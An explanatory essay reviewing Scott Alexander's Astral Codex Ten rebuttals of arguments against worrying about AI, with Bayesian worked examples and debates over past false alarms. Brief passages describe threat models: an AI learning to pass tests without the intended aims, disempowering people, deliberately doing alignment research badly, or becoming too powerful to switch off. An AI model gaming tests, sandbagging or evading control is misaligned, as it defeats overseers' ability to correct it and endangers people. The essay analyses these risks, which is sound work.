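# Astral Codex Ten's rebuttals of common arguments against worrying about AI

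## The three essays and what they try to show

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He started its predecessor, Slate Star Codex, in 2013 and the current blog in January 2021. Its *Sitemap* for 2024 lists posts on subjects as varied as prisons, early Christianity, the genetics of schizophrenia and the drug Ozempic. The blog is also a meeting place for the rationalist community, an internet movement devoted to reasoning well that overlaps heavily with the field of AI safety. In 2024 Alexander published three essays there about why people do not worry, or stop worrying, about AI.

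### Why some people worry about advanced AI

Part of the case for worry is the pace of progress. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, looks at the length of the coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete. Before 2024 that length doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. It now doubles every four months, an eightfold increase each year. AI research needs these same skills, so AI could speed up its own development. 80,000 Hours thinks this feedback loop might produce three to five years of progress in less than one.

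The other part is control. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its outputs do well on tests, rather than writing its aims into it by hand. But the tests only approximate what people want, and a system can learn to pass them without learning what the testers had in mind. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gives the pessimistic argument that value systems like ours are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so an AI will probably end up with a different one. It would then have a reason to remove or disempower people who stood in its way. If it is also much more capable than they are, they may not be able to stop it.

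Some of the danger comes from AI that does what it's told. A company or a faction within a government could build a very powerful AI that obeys it perfectly and use that AI to rule everyone else. Someone could also make a biological weapon with an AI's help.

AI worry is the view that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, including human extinction. It does not require thinking that catastrophe is likely. In a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) carried that March, Alexander collected widely varying estimates of the risk from people who all thought it too large to ignore. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said 2% and the philosopher William MacAskill 3%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said 10 to 20%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, seemed to be above 90%.

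### The essays

Astral Codex Ten published the earliest essay, *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument*, in late April 2024. It argues against the inference that because people once feared something else and were wrong, fears about AI are wrong too. Alexander took the name from a Twitter thread about old fears of coffee, though he says he more often hears the argument made with overpopulation or global cooling as the example.

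Astral Codex Ten published *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* on 18 September 2024. It is about why a behaviour that people named in advance as a sign of dangerous AI no longer seems frightening once a real system exhibits it. Two incidents prompted the essay, one involving an automated research system from the Japanese startup Sakana and the other involving OpenAI's o1 model, nicknamed Strawberry.

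*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* followed in the week of 18 November 2024. It disputes the inference that people can ignore a warning about the next step because nothing happened after the earlier warnings. Alexander's example is a doctor who warns a patient against each larger dose of an untested drug.

All three essays concern complacency, but their arguments differ. The coffee argument draws on fears about other subjects, which raises the question of whether those fears are evidence about AI. The anti-caution argument draws on past warnings about AI itself, which are at least on the right subject, so the issue is what they claimed and how much the absence of harm counts against them. The September essay does not answer an opponent in the same way. Alexander shares the reaction he describes, finds decent reasons for it, and admits that he "can't even say this is wrong" of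 the pattern as a whole. But it bothers him that the pattern makes it hard to settle in advance on a red line, a behaviour that would make people stop.

### Alexander's own position

Alexander doesn't state in any of the three essays how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. The best source for that is *My AI Opinions*, which he posted on Astral Codex Ten on 11 June 2026, about a year and a half after the last of the three essays. Someone had misread his beliefs, and he wanted a single page he could send people to when they asked.

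He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war or similar disaster and no international pause in AI research. He argues that AI is in one sense already clever enough, since it can answer quantum physics questions that are harder than most office work. It still gets confused, makes things up and struggles to act on its own over long stretches, but he thinks these faults are shrinking at a steady rate. AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up AI research, though he calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model. It could come later if computing power runs short, which he expects around 2028, or if the other faults of current systems have been hiding a limit in how they learn.

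The definition covers what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it that way, and readers immediately misunderstood this. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten objected that if AGI came by 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered a bet on it. But Alexander treats the spread of AI through the economy as a separate step. He gives only a 25% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs less than three years after AGI. Another commenter multiplied this by the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and got a one in sixteen chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by 2030. That is a rough minimum, since it treats the two steps as independent and leaves out other routes, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a very fast spread. Even so, it is far below the one in four that the first commenter wanted to bet on.

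Alexander imagines a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to eliminate humanity. He would say 50% if companies worked on safety only as much as normal commercial incentives encouraged. His estimate is lower partly because he hopes that AI good enough to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI aims that people can live with, will arrive before AI powerful enough to overthrow anyone, and could then do the work for us. He is not sure of this, because alignment may be unusually hard to train for, since so much of it is closer to philosophy than to work that can be scored, and a system with bad aims might do the research badly on purpose.

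He adds that if those first AIs spare humanity, there is a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The AI might be partly misaligned or loyal to a regime with abhorrent values, or a war or an engineered plague might intervene. Thirty percent of the remaining 80% is 24 percentage points, so his figures imply a 44% chance of one outcome or the other, though Alexander does not state this total. When he writes "p(doom)", the community's shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, he means the 20%.

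The 20% estimate is not very solid, as he admits. He also puts a 40% chance on the United States and China agreeing to a well-designed pause in time, and he notes that this should, on the face of it, lower the 20% to 12%. He keeps it at 20% because he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and that a pause mostly postpones the danger. He concedes that he may just be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low, so the estimate is best read as a rounded personal judgment. He describes himself as more optimistic about alignment than the average person who thinks about AI safety, and more pessimistic than the average member of the public.

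### Defeating an argument for calm

The 2024 essays try to show that certain arguments against worrying about AI do not work. This is a much smaller task than showing that AI is dangerous, and the essays do not make a case for that 20%.

Suppose a hiker picks a mushroom and says it must be safe because a friend once worried about a different mushroom and was wrong. That argument is worthless, but this doesn't show that the mushroom is poisonous, and someone would have to examine it to find out whether it is.

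The same holds for probabilities. A reader might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, then drop to 2% after hearing the coffee argument. If Alexander then persuades this reader that the coffee argument is no evidence against catastrophe, the reader should go back to 20%. The argument's failure could not justify going up to 60%. A reader who was at 2% all along, for reasons unrelated to the coffee argument, has no reason to change that estimate.

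In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander described the mistake of arguing that AI will be fine because its future is completely uncertain. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Complete uncertainty does not show that AI will be fine, or that it will be a disaster because nobody can prove it safe.

How much the essays matter to a reader depends on why that reader isn't worried about AI. Many people have reasons that the essays don't address. Under the June 2026 post, one commenter suggested that AI may need to learn the way an infant does, through a body and its senses, and that getting this right could take until long after 2045. Another took stock market prices as a sign that investors expect AI to be lucrative without being wildly disruptive. Alexander doesn't share the view of researchers who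 regard AI as a normal technology, but he leaves some room for it in his forecasts. These are claims about AI or the evidence on it, and all three essays could be entirely right without refuting them.

The separation is not complete, though, because Alexander's reply to the anti-caution argument relies on a positive claim about AI, that it must become powerful enough to be dangerous at some level of progress. He says it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. Most people would probably grant this modest assumption, but the reply is weaker for anyone who rejects it.

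### Updating and the likelihood ratio

Much of the dispute is about how far a piece of evidence should change someone's opinion. Alexander wants readers to judge this "in a Bayesian way", a reference to Bayes' rule, the formula for changing, or "updating", a probability in light of evidence.

Imagine that you buy a house with an old boiler. It is either sound or faulty, and from what you know the two are equally likely. Suppose a faulty boiler of this type has a 20% chance of breaking down in any one winter, and a sound one a 5% chance. In your first winter it breaks down. That event was four times as probable if the boiler was faulty as if it was sound (20% against 5%), and this factor of four is the likelihood ratio. The rule is to multiply the odds you started with by the ratio:

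new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

You began at odds of 1 to 1, so the odds that the boiler is faulty are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Now suppose the winter passes without trouble. A faulty boiler had an 80% chance of getting through it and a sound one 95%, so the ratio is 80 to 95, or about 0.84. Your probability that the boiler is faulty falls from 50% to about 46%, a change of four points, compared with thirty after a breakdown. The quiet winter is weak evidence that the boiler is sound, because even a faulty boiler gets through most winters.

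Your starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If a surveyor had given you good reason to put the chance of a fault at one in ten, your odds before the winter would have been 1 to 9. A breakdown would have raised them to 4 to 9, or about a 31% chance. Two people who start with different odds can see the same breakdown, agree on the likelihood ratio, and still disagree about whether to replace the boiler.

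Some facts should not change anyone's mind about a given question. If you are wondering whether your boiler is faulty, learning that a stranger in another town once worried about a car that turned out to be fine should not change your estimate. The stranger's false alarm was equally likely whether your boiler is sound or faulty, so the likelihood ratio is one and the odds stay the same.

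## The argument from past fears that proved groundless

On 31 December 2023 the technology writer Daniel Jeffries posted a Twitter thread about the history of coffee. Days later, when it had more than 800,000 views, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted much of it in *AI #45*, part of his weekly AI newsletter. Jeffries says that coffee faced slander, moral attacks and legal trouble for hundreds of years, and that much of this was about power. By his account, kings and queens thought that coffee houses bred revolution, so they shut them down, taxed them and arrested the owners. Some leaders in the Islamic world issued fatwas against coffee as an intoxicant. The opposition failed, and later generations forgot about it. Jeffries expects the same to happen with AI because he thinks it is too useful to stop.

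Much of this is a forecast about public opinion, and it could come true even if AI were dangerous, just as people got used to cigarettes. But Jeffries also expects "doomer predictions of the end times" to recede as people discover how useful AI is. Many readers took him to mean that those predictions are as baseless as the old fears of coffee.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, helped to spread the comparison. *Yann LeCun Tweets*, an archive of his posts, shows that around the new year he shared the start of the thread with the comment "Who knew that coffee destroyed the fabric of society". He posted similar jokes about jazz and public libraries, and asked readers for their "typewriter P(doom) number". He was mocking the worry rather than arguing against it, but he plainly endorsed the comparison. He still compares AI to old technologies. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported in June that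 he had likened an American block on foreigners' use of Anthropic's most advanced models to banning the printing press. That was a complaint about who gets access, though, and he allowed that safety could justify some limits.

Set out in steps, the coffee argument is:

1. People once feared that coffee would do great harm.
2. It did not.
3. People now fear that AI will do great harm.
4. So AI will not do great harm either.

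The conclusion follows only if something connects the two fears. Hardly anyone would say that AI resembles coffee in the ways that matter for safety. A more plausible link is that fears of this kind nearly always prove groundless, and coffee is one example. That is a claim about a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class (here, some group of past fears) that turned out a given way.

### Alexander looks for a better version

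Alexander first replies that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asks how we know AI isn't more like those. Others had answered Jeffries the same way. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, quoted in *AI #45*, pointed out that the thread would work equally well against people who worried about crack in the 1980s or the mass marketing of oxycodone.

Since the people who use the argument are often intelligent, Alexander tries to work out what else they might mean. They might mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but their examples include coffee, overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or they might mean that predictions of doom have a terrible record because the world has never ended. That doesn't explain the coffee example either, and overpopulation and global cooling were supposed to kill a lot of people, not everyone. He says that predictions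 of mass death have come true, as with the Black Plague, the Second World War and AIDS.

He dismisses both ideas too quickly. If the same people also cite global cooling, they aren't relying only on a principle about technology, but the principle could still be true. One commenter pointed out that dropping the restriction to technology gives a broader rule about threats. Another knew someone who would deny that anybody predicted those three disasters far enough ahead. This matters because the argument is about warnings, and a plague that nobody foresaw doesn't show that a warning came true.

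In Alexander's parody of the argument, he once heard of someone who thought halibut weren't a kind of fish, and that person was wrong, so AI is also a kind of fish. Nobody would accept this, and he asks why the same reasoning sounds more convincing when the example is coffee. Part of the reason is that people have feared both coffee and AI, so someone who thinks people are bad at judging danger has a reason to mention coffee but not halibut. The parody rebuts the four steps above, but not the claim about base rates.

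### Rutherford and Szilard

Alexander then finds that he has come close to making the same mistake himself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about advanced AI, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had thought this a good warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But put unkindly, the argument is that one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligence is possible too. He can't see how this is better than the coffee argument, and tries three ways of making sense of both.

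Each story might be an existence proof, a single case showing that confident people can be wrong. Alexander thinks this achieves very little. Meeting a lottery winner wouldn't convince you that you'll win too. One counterexample refutes only someone who is absolutely certain, and few people are. Russell's story is slightly better evidence than the lottery winner, though it is still one case, chosen because it is striking. Rutherford was a leading expert speaking about his own subject, so his mistake bears on how far to trust experts who call something impossible.

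The stories might instead be reminders of similar cases. The coffee story reminds readers of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and the Rutherford story reminds them of people who said that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. But people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and al-Qaeda, and some things that experts called impossible, such as perpetual motion, really were. Anyone using these reminders properly would have to show that groundless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander says that this is "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'", and that insisting on it would rule out most discussion.

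His comparison needs some care because how often warnings are right is a separate question from how often disasters arrive without enough warning. Tobacco shows that people can worry too little, but to know whether to believe a new warning, you need to know how often earlier ones, including any about tobacco, proved right.

### One piece of evidence among many

The last possibility is that the coffee example is a small part of a larger case. Someone who thinks Russia will win its war with Ukraine may write an article about Russia's good tanks without thinking that the tanks alone prove it. Such a writer wants readers to shift their views a little and wait for more evidence.

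Alexander's answer depends on how the writer chose tanks as the topic. Suppose a hundred things matter as much as tanks. In a fairly even war, Russia will be ahead on some of them, so a writer looking for a Russian advantage will find one, and you learn almost nothing from it. If the writer picked a topic at random and it happened to favour Russia, you learn a little.

An example with invented numbers (not Alexander's) illustrates the same reasoning. Suppose there have been 100 warnings about new things, and you think it equally likely that 50 or 90 of them were false alarms. Someone who wants to reassure you searches the records for a false alarm and finds the one about coffee. They were certain to find one in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and your odds don't change. Ten false alarms found this way wouldn't change them either, since there are at least 50 to choose from.

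Now suppose they draw one of the 100 warnings out of a hat, and it is a false alarm. The chance of that was 90% if 90 were false and 50% if 50 were, so the ratio is 1.8 to 1 in favour of 90. This raises your confidence that 90 were false to about 64%. If you knew nothing else about AI and treated the AI warning as another draw from the same hat, the chance that it is true would fall from 30% to about 24%. Even if you kept drawing until you were sure that 90 were false, that chance would still be 10%, which is high for a catastrophe.

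Jeffries did not choose his example at random. Alexander thinks that even if Jeffries had, one random case would be weak evidence compared with everything else we know about whether particular things are dangerous. He ends the essay by saying that he still doesn't understand what people who use the argument are thinking.

In a footnote he adds that coffee houses aren't even a good example, because rulers feared they would help revolutionaries, and they did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. The researcher known as Davidad had made the same point to Jeffries. Charles II tried to ban coffee houses in 1675, and in 1688 the Dutch used the networks that had formed in them to get English lords to invite an invasion. The king's fear was reasonable from his point of view, even if most people now are glad of the outcome.

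### Cowen and the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander wonders whether the whole disagreement comes down to how people respond to uncertainty. Some take any uncertainty as a sign that things will be fine, which he called the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy in a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post on Tyler Cowen. Others multiply even a 1% chance of disaster by its size and become very worried.

Cowen observes that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era knew what it would bring, and that going ahead with fire was still good on balance. He also distrusts long arguments for doom, because destruction is easy to describe while the ways a changed society might hold together are hard to imagine, so people get gloomier the longer they think about an unknown future. He grants that AI could destroy us, but calls this a distant possibility, like every other future one might picture, and thinks we should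 go ahead with AI.

Alexander looks for the strongest form of this argument and tries three. One is that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't. He replies that if an alien starship a hundred miles long were heading for Earth, we would have no idea what was going to happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. You could say that humanity has made about a hundred major inventions and none has wiped it out, a base rate of 0%. But he can answer that about a dozen times a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human-like one and wiped it out, a base rate of 100%. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis". His species example is loose, since nobody invented *Homo erectus*, but he only needs it to be about as good as the one it answers.

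Another version is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, so it has a 1% chance. But this treats all the futures as equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by thinking of additional harmless ones. The last version is that we should treat the probability of an unproven danger as zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between humans, when nobody had yet done a study. When he wrote the post, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%.

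None of this quite answers Cowen's point about gloomy thinking, though the coffee essay comes closer. Alexander says there that if people have a bias towards worry, they may also have a bias towards ignoring problems that are frightening or expensive to fix, and that working out which bias to correct for is as hard as the original question. This is a fair reply, but it favours neither side. Cowen's examples of fire and printing still depend on past technologies being a good guide to AI.

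### Whether prophecies of doom have a bad record

Some commenters on Alexander's essay made a better case than Jeffries had. One wrote that nearly every new technology has attracted dire warnings, and that nearly all of those warnings were mostly or completely wrong. The commenter concluded that before you look at any evidence about AI, you should start out thinking that it almost certainly won't kill everyone, but added that this is no excuse for ignoring the evidence.

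Another commenter explained why someone might stop there anyway, more convincingly than the essay does. Alexander had once described reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. A person who knows that clever people can talk them into anything may sensibly give up on the arguments and look at the record, which is that many people have predicted the end of the world and we are still here. The commenter says the coffee argument is this reasoning shortened to a sentence or two.

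A third commenter proposed the rule that most threats don't come to pass when the people promoting them stand to gain from being believed. Thomas Edison is a good example. He sold direct current, and in the 1880s he used public electrocutions of animals to frighten people about his rival's alternating current. The rule applies less to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who are warning about their own life's work. It also gives reason to doubt reassurance from anyone with a product to sell.

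Ben Landau-Taylor gives the fullest version of the historical case in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He finds that popular fears of technology destroying civilisation began after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told parliament that the next great war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War did. People later feared radioactive fallout covering the Earth, famine from overpopulation in the 1970s, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and a planet too hot to live on.

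Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern each time. Thinkers describe something that really would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, on much weaker assumptions. Journalists and activists drop the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years people lose interest.

He thinks AI fits this pattern. The idea that superhuman machines might be dangerous is old and, to him, fairly obvious. The current movement adds the claim that they are coming soon, and he finds the reasoning for that claim poor. He quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's admission that her 2020 forecast assumed a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was easier to analyse. He also gives no weight to surveys of when researchers expect superhuman AI. He says that, apart from the models and stories, there is only a group of well-read experts with a feeling that it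 will be soon.

Even so, he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. His history is best read as a reason not to be swayed merely by how many people fear AI. If some apocalypse always has a large audience, the size of that audience is little evidence of whether this one is real. That removes one reason for worry, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. The case for "soon" also rests on more than forecasting models. 80,000 Hours reports rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, based on tests of real systems.

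It is also hard to tell which warnings on his list were wrong. The prediction of nuclear winter is untested because there hasn't been a large nuclear war, though he cites the behaviour of smoke from oil fires and wildfires as evidence against the models. The warning about pollution may have been right and useful, since by his own account rich countries dealt with the problem in the 1970s by requiring industry to clean up. No list of warnings about human extinction could include one that came true, because no one would be alive to write it.

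### What people actually feared

The historical fears of trains and electricity were narrower than is sometimes claimed. Sarah Guo, who founded the venture capital firm Conviction, told a *New York Times* DealBook Summit panel that people had once seen all sorts of technologies, including these two, as "the end of the world". Victorian doctors did worry that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and railway by-laws put "insane persons" in a separate carriage. That fear was silly, but it was about madness on trains. New Yorkers had good reason to fear electricity in the 1880s. Overhead wires were killing people, including a lineman named John Feeks, whose body hung smouldering in the wires for most of an hour, and the public wanted the cables buried. Landau-Taylor, who has good reason to want more examples, also finds no popular fear that trains or electric light would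 end civilisation.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, did inspire fears of the end of the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, saying it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But physicists had looked into this and agreed that the collider was safe. AI researchers have not agreed that AI is safe. In his post on Cowen, Alexander cites a survey suggesting that the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10%.

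The millennium bug could count for either side, because it may have been a groundless fear or a disaster that people prevented. Many programs stored years as two digits, and people feared that computers running banks, hospitals and power grids would fail on 1 January 2000. Very little happened, perhaps because programmers had been fixing the problem for over a decade. But one of Alexander's commenters recalled that about half of small businesses had done nothing, and they came through fine too. Perhaps they used software that someone else had fixed, or could manage for a while on paper.

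The blogger algon33 goes further in *the doomers were right*, an October 2025 post arguing that many of the warnings people now laugh at came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems, and coffee houses did breed revolutionaries. algon33 doesn't prove some of the post's claims, such as that television and the internet have destroyed people's ability to read complex works, and concedes that the warnings were often exaggerated and that most of the changes were worth having. One reader objected that picking out successes is no better than picking out failures, and that only an unbiased collection could settle the matter. Another noted that these are all warnings of social decline, which tell us little about extinction. Still, algon33 shows that whether a warning came true can depend on how it is worded. Someone counting old warnings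 would have to decide whether people had been saying that coffee houses would help rebels, which was right, or that they would destroy society, which was wrong.

### What a fair count would need

A fair count of past warnings would need a rule for which ones to include, set before anyone checked how they turned out. The warnings should come from documents of the time, since people tend to remember the embarrassing ones. Each would need a record of the predicted harm, its severity and timing, and the share of relevant experts who believed it. The count would also need a rule for dangers that people averted, and for warnings like nuclear winter that depend on something that hasn't happened.

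None of the writers in this dispute has made such a count, and any count would involve a trade-off between the number of cases and their similarity to AI. There are plenty of past fears about new technology, but many of them resemble railway madness more than AI risk. Extinction warnings that many leading experts took seriously are much closer to AI, but there are only a handful, perhaps including those about nuclear weapons, which are still a danger.

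Even a good count of past warnings would only give you a starting point. If one comparable warning in fifty had come true, the odds would start at 1 to 49. Evidence about AI that you'd be ten times as likely to see if the danger were real would raise them to 10 to 49, or a probability of about 17%. Someone who thought the same evidence was equally likely either way would stay at 2%, and the two of you would have to resolve that difference by arguing about the evidence on AI.

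## The argument that earlier warnings about AI have failed

Earlier warnings about AI are more relevant here than old fears of coffee and trains. By late 2024, people had been giving these warnings for years without a catastrophe, and some listeners concluded that they could ignore the next one. Alexander calls this the generalized anti-caution argument, because people could use it to dismiss any warning that comes before the harm does.

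In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows if it's safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The doctor then warns against going higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and later 500 mg, and is fine both times. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong three times, takes 1000 mg, and dies.

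The patient has confused a warning with a failed prediction. A prediction fails when someone says something will happen by a stated point and it doesn't. The doctor said only that each dose might be harmful, which fairly described what anyone knew at the time. The patient is partly right, since a doctor who would give the same warning at every dose adds no information by giving it a fourth time. But the patient still needs some reason to think that 1000 mg is safe, and having survived half that dose is weak evidence.

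### Ukraine, Biden and the size of AI models

During the war in Ukraine, some people feared that Vladimir Putin would use a nuclear weapon if the West sent Ukraine too much military aid. The West sent HIMARS rocket launchers, ATACMS missiles and F-16 fighter jets, and Putin did not use one. Some commentators decided that this refuted the fear and that the West should escalate as far as it could. Alexander replies that some provocation, such as a nuclear strike on Moscow, would certainly start a world war, and that nobody except perhaps Putin knows how much provocation it would take.

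A commenter at Astral Codex Ten followed the post's links to these commentators and found seven tweets, some of which argued something else. One listed the times Putin himself had made nuclear threats over new weapons, and treated the threats as a habit of Russian foreign policy. This argument is better because Putin, unlike the doctor, presumably has some idea where his own limit is, so a threat from him comes closer to a prediction. Each threat he fails to carry out is a reason to take the next less seriously.

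Alexander's next example is a mistake of his own. Republicans said in 2020 that Joe Biden had dementia, but Biden debated well. They said it again in 2022, but he gave a good State of the Union address. When they repeated it in 2024, Alexander thought they had discredited themselves and dismissed the claim. He later decided he should have considered Biden's age. He puts the chance that an old man develops dementia at about 4% a year, which gives an 8% chance that Biden had developed it in the two years since Alexander last considered the question. Some commenters thought the Republicans had been right all along, and pointed to how seldom Biden appeared in public. If so, the earlier warnings weren't false alarms. Biden's absences were also better evidence than the average rate of dementia among men his age, because they were specific to him.

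With AI, the steps are increases in model size, which is roughly measured by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. By Alexander's account, a bill called SB 1047 would have required exhaustive safety tests for any model above 10^25 FLOP, a little more than the largest then in existence. Some people objected that safety advocates had panicked about models of 10^23 and then 10^24 FLOP, which turned out to be safe, and were now panicking about 10^25. Each of these steps is a tenfold increase, while the patient never multiplied the dose by more than two and a half at a time.

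### How much a safe step should change your mind

A safe step is still some evidence that later steps will be safe. Alexander compares two theories about Putin, one in which each new weapon carries a 2% chance of a nuclear response and one in which it carries none. If the two theories start out equally likely and three weapons bring no response, the risky theory drops only from 50% to 48.5%, because each safe weapon multiplies its odds by 0.98. Alexander doesn't take the calculation further, but by the same method the risky theory would fall to 33% after 35 safe steps and 12% after 100.

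A more confident warning loses credibility much faster when the predicted event doesn't happen. Alexander imagines Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. Suppose she puts the chance at 90% and you think it is close to zero, but you give both views equal weight and settle on 45%. After three Republican terms without a dictatorship, your estimate should fall to 0.09%. Someone who said 2% each time would not have made failed predictions, as Penny did, and would have lost very little credibility.

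But the 2% calculation doesn't fit Alexander's account of the danger. He says Penny's case is different because the chance of a dictatorship doesn't grow with each election, while the chance of a reaction from Putin grows with each provocation. Yet his calculation keeps the risk at 2% every time. A safe step makes the next one look slightly safer if the risk is fixed, but it can make the next one look more dangerous if there is a hidden threshold.

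Suppose (the numbers are not Alexander's) that you see a 90% chance of a threshold somewhere in the next ten steps, equally likely to be at any of them, and a 10% chance of none. The first step carries a 9% risk. If five steps pass safely, half of the 90% is ruled out, leaving 45 percentage points for a threshold and 10 for none. The chance that a threshold exists has fallen to 45 out of 55, or 82%, so you should be a little less worried overall. But the remaining 45 points are spread over only five steps, with nine on each, so the risk of the next step has risen to 9 out of 55, or 16%, and you should be more worried about that step than you were about the first.

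*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same pattern in searches for something that may not be there. With each failed try, the chance of ever finding it falls, but the chance of finding it on the next try rises.

### When to give up

Several readers objected that the essay assumes the harm is inevitable and gives no point at which to stop expecting it. Satya Benson, commenting at Astral Codex Ten, asked how high a dose the patient would have to survive before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless. The ten-step example does have a stopping point, since the chance that a threshold exists falls to 47% after nine safe steps and to zero after ten. Another commenter gave a similar example, in which you start out 99% sure that something will happen on one of the next 1,000 days. After 990 days without it, the odds that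 it will still happen are about even.

Alexander's own answer, which used Fidel Castro as an example, was that when a pundit wrongly predicts Castro's imminent death, you should go back to the actuarial table, which gives the chance of dying at each age. A commenter pointed out that you couldn't do this indefinitely, since a Castro who reached 150 would need some other explanation. Alexander agreed, and said that in the background you are also weighing the theory that Castro is immortal. That theory starts out extremely improbable, and the ordinary one allows for some very long lives, so even his reaching 110 should barely make immortality more probable. If he reached 150, immortality could become the more likely explanation.

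This works for Castro because we know how long people live. When someone asked about drugs and AI, where we have no comparable data, another commenter replied that you can still write down where you think the danger might lie. For AI, it isn't obvious whether to measure the steps in time, computing power or training data, but the mathematics is the same whichever you choose.

However, the choice of range matters a lot. If someone spreads the same 90% over a hundred steps instead of ten, five safe steps lower the chance of a threshold only to 89.5%. Someone who never says how far the range extends can keep warning indefinitely without having to lower their estimate. So Alexander's defence works best for people who have committed to a range in advance.

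His assumption that AI will be dangerous by 2500 concerns hacking and terrorism, which fall well short of human extinction. You could be certain that AI will one day be able to do serious damage and still doubt that it will ever be able to kill everyone. The essay makes a good case for testing each new model for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't argue that those abilities will eventually grow to include causing human extinction.

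### Whether practice makes the next step safer

One commenter thought that taking the steps might itself reduce the danger. On this view, Putin's threats had lost their force because he complained so loudly early in the war, so letting Ukraine fire ATACMS missiles into Russia was safer in 2024 than it would have been at the start. Similarly, people who have practised stopping hostile AIs of 10^26 FLOP, and have plenty of AIs that size on their own side, could probably stop one of 10^27.

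Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a fuller version of this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They reply that engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing successive versions and fixing what went wrong. They argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way, without anyone finding a single solution to alignment.

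Barnett and colleagues are answering Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that trial and error will fail when it matters most. In the book's argument, engineers can test their ideas and survive the failures only while AI is too weak to kill everyone. After that, their methods have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the break will be so sharp. They expect AI to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, it is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They think people will still be able to notice and correct problems during that stage.

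The drug example leaves out the value of practice, since the patient learns nothing from a safe dose except that it was safe. But in the ten-step example, practice would have to give people a 45% chance of coping with the threshold when they reached it, just to bring the risk of the sixth step back down to 9%. Practice might help more than that if the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 can't show whether it would, because engineers never had to correct a model in that series that was able to defeat them.

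Another commenter doubted that the defenders would be so well placed. A tenfold increase in computing power might matter more than the difference between monkeys and humans. The weaker AIs would also have to be trustworthy and work together, though some would belong to rival companies and others to countries at war.

### Whether anyone made a prediction that failed

In his reply, Alexander grants, for the sake of argument, that safety advocates warned about earlier models. One of his harshest critics at Astral Codex Ten had assumed that failed predictions existed, but admitted having no idea where to find them.

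Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, made the accusation while moderating the DealBook panel on which Sarah Guo compared AI with trains. He said that people were starting to discount the safety movement's predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". A blogger who belongs to that movement collected several such accusations and found no failed prediction in any of them. Some were about calls for regulation, such as the open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, which gave no date for a disaster. Others were about Geoffrey Hinton, who was accused of crying wolf. He predicted in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proven wrong before 2043.

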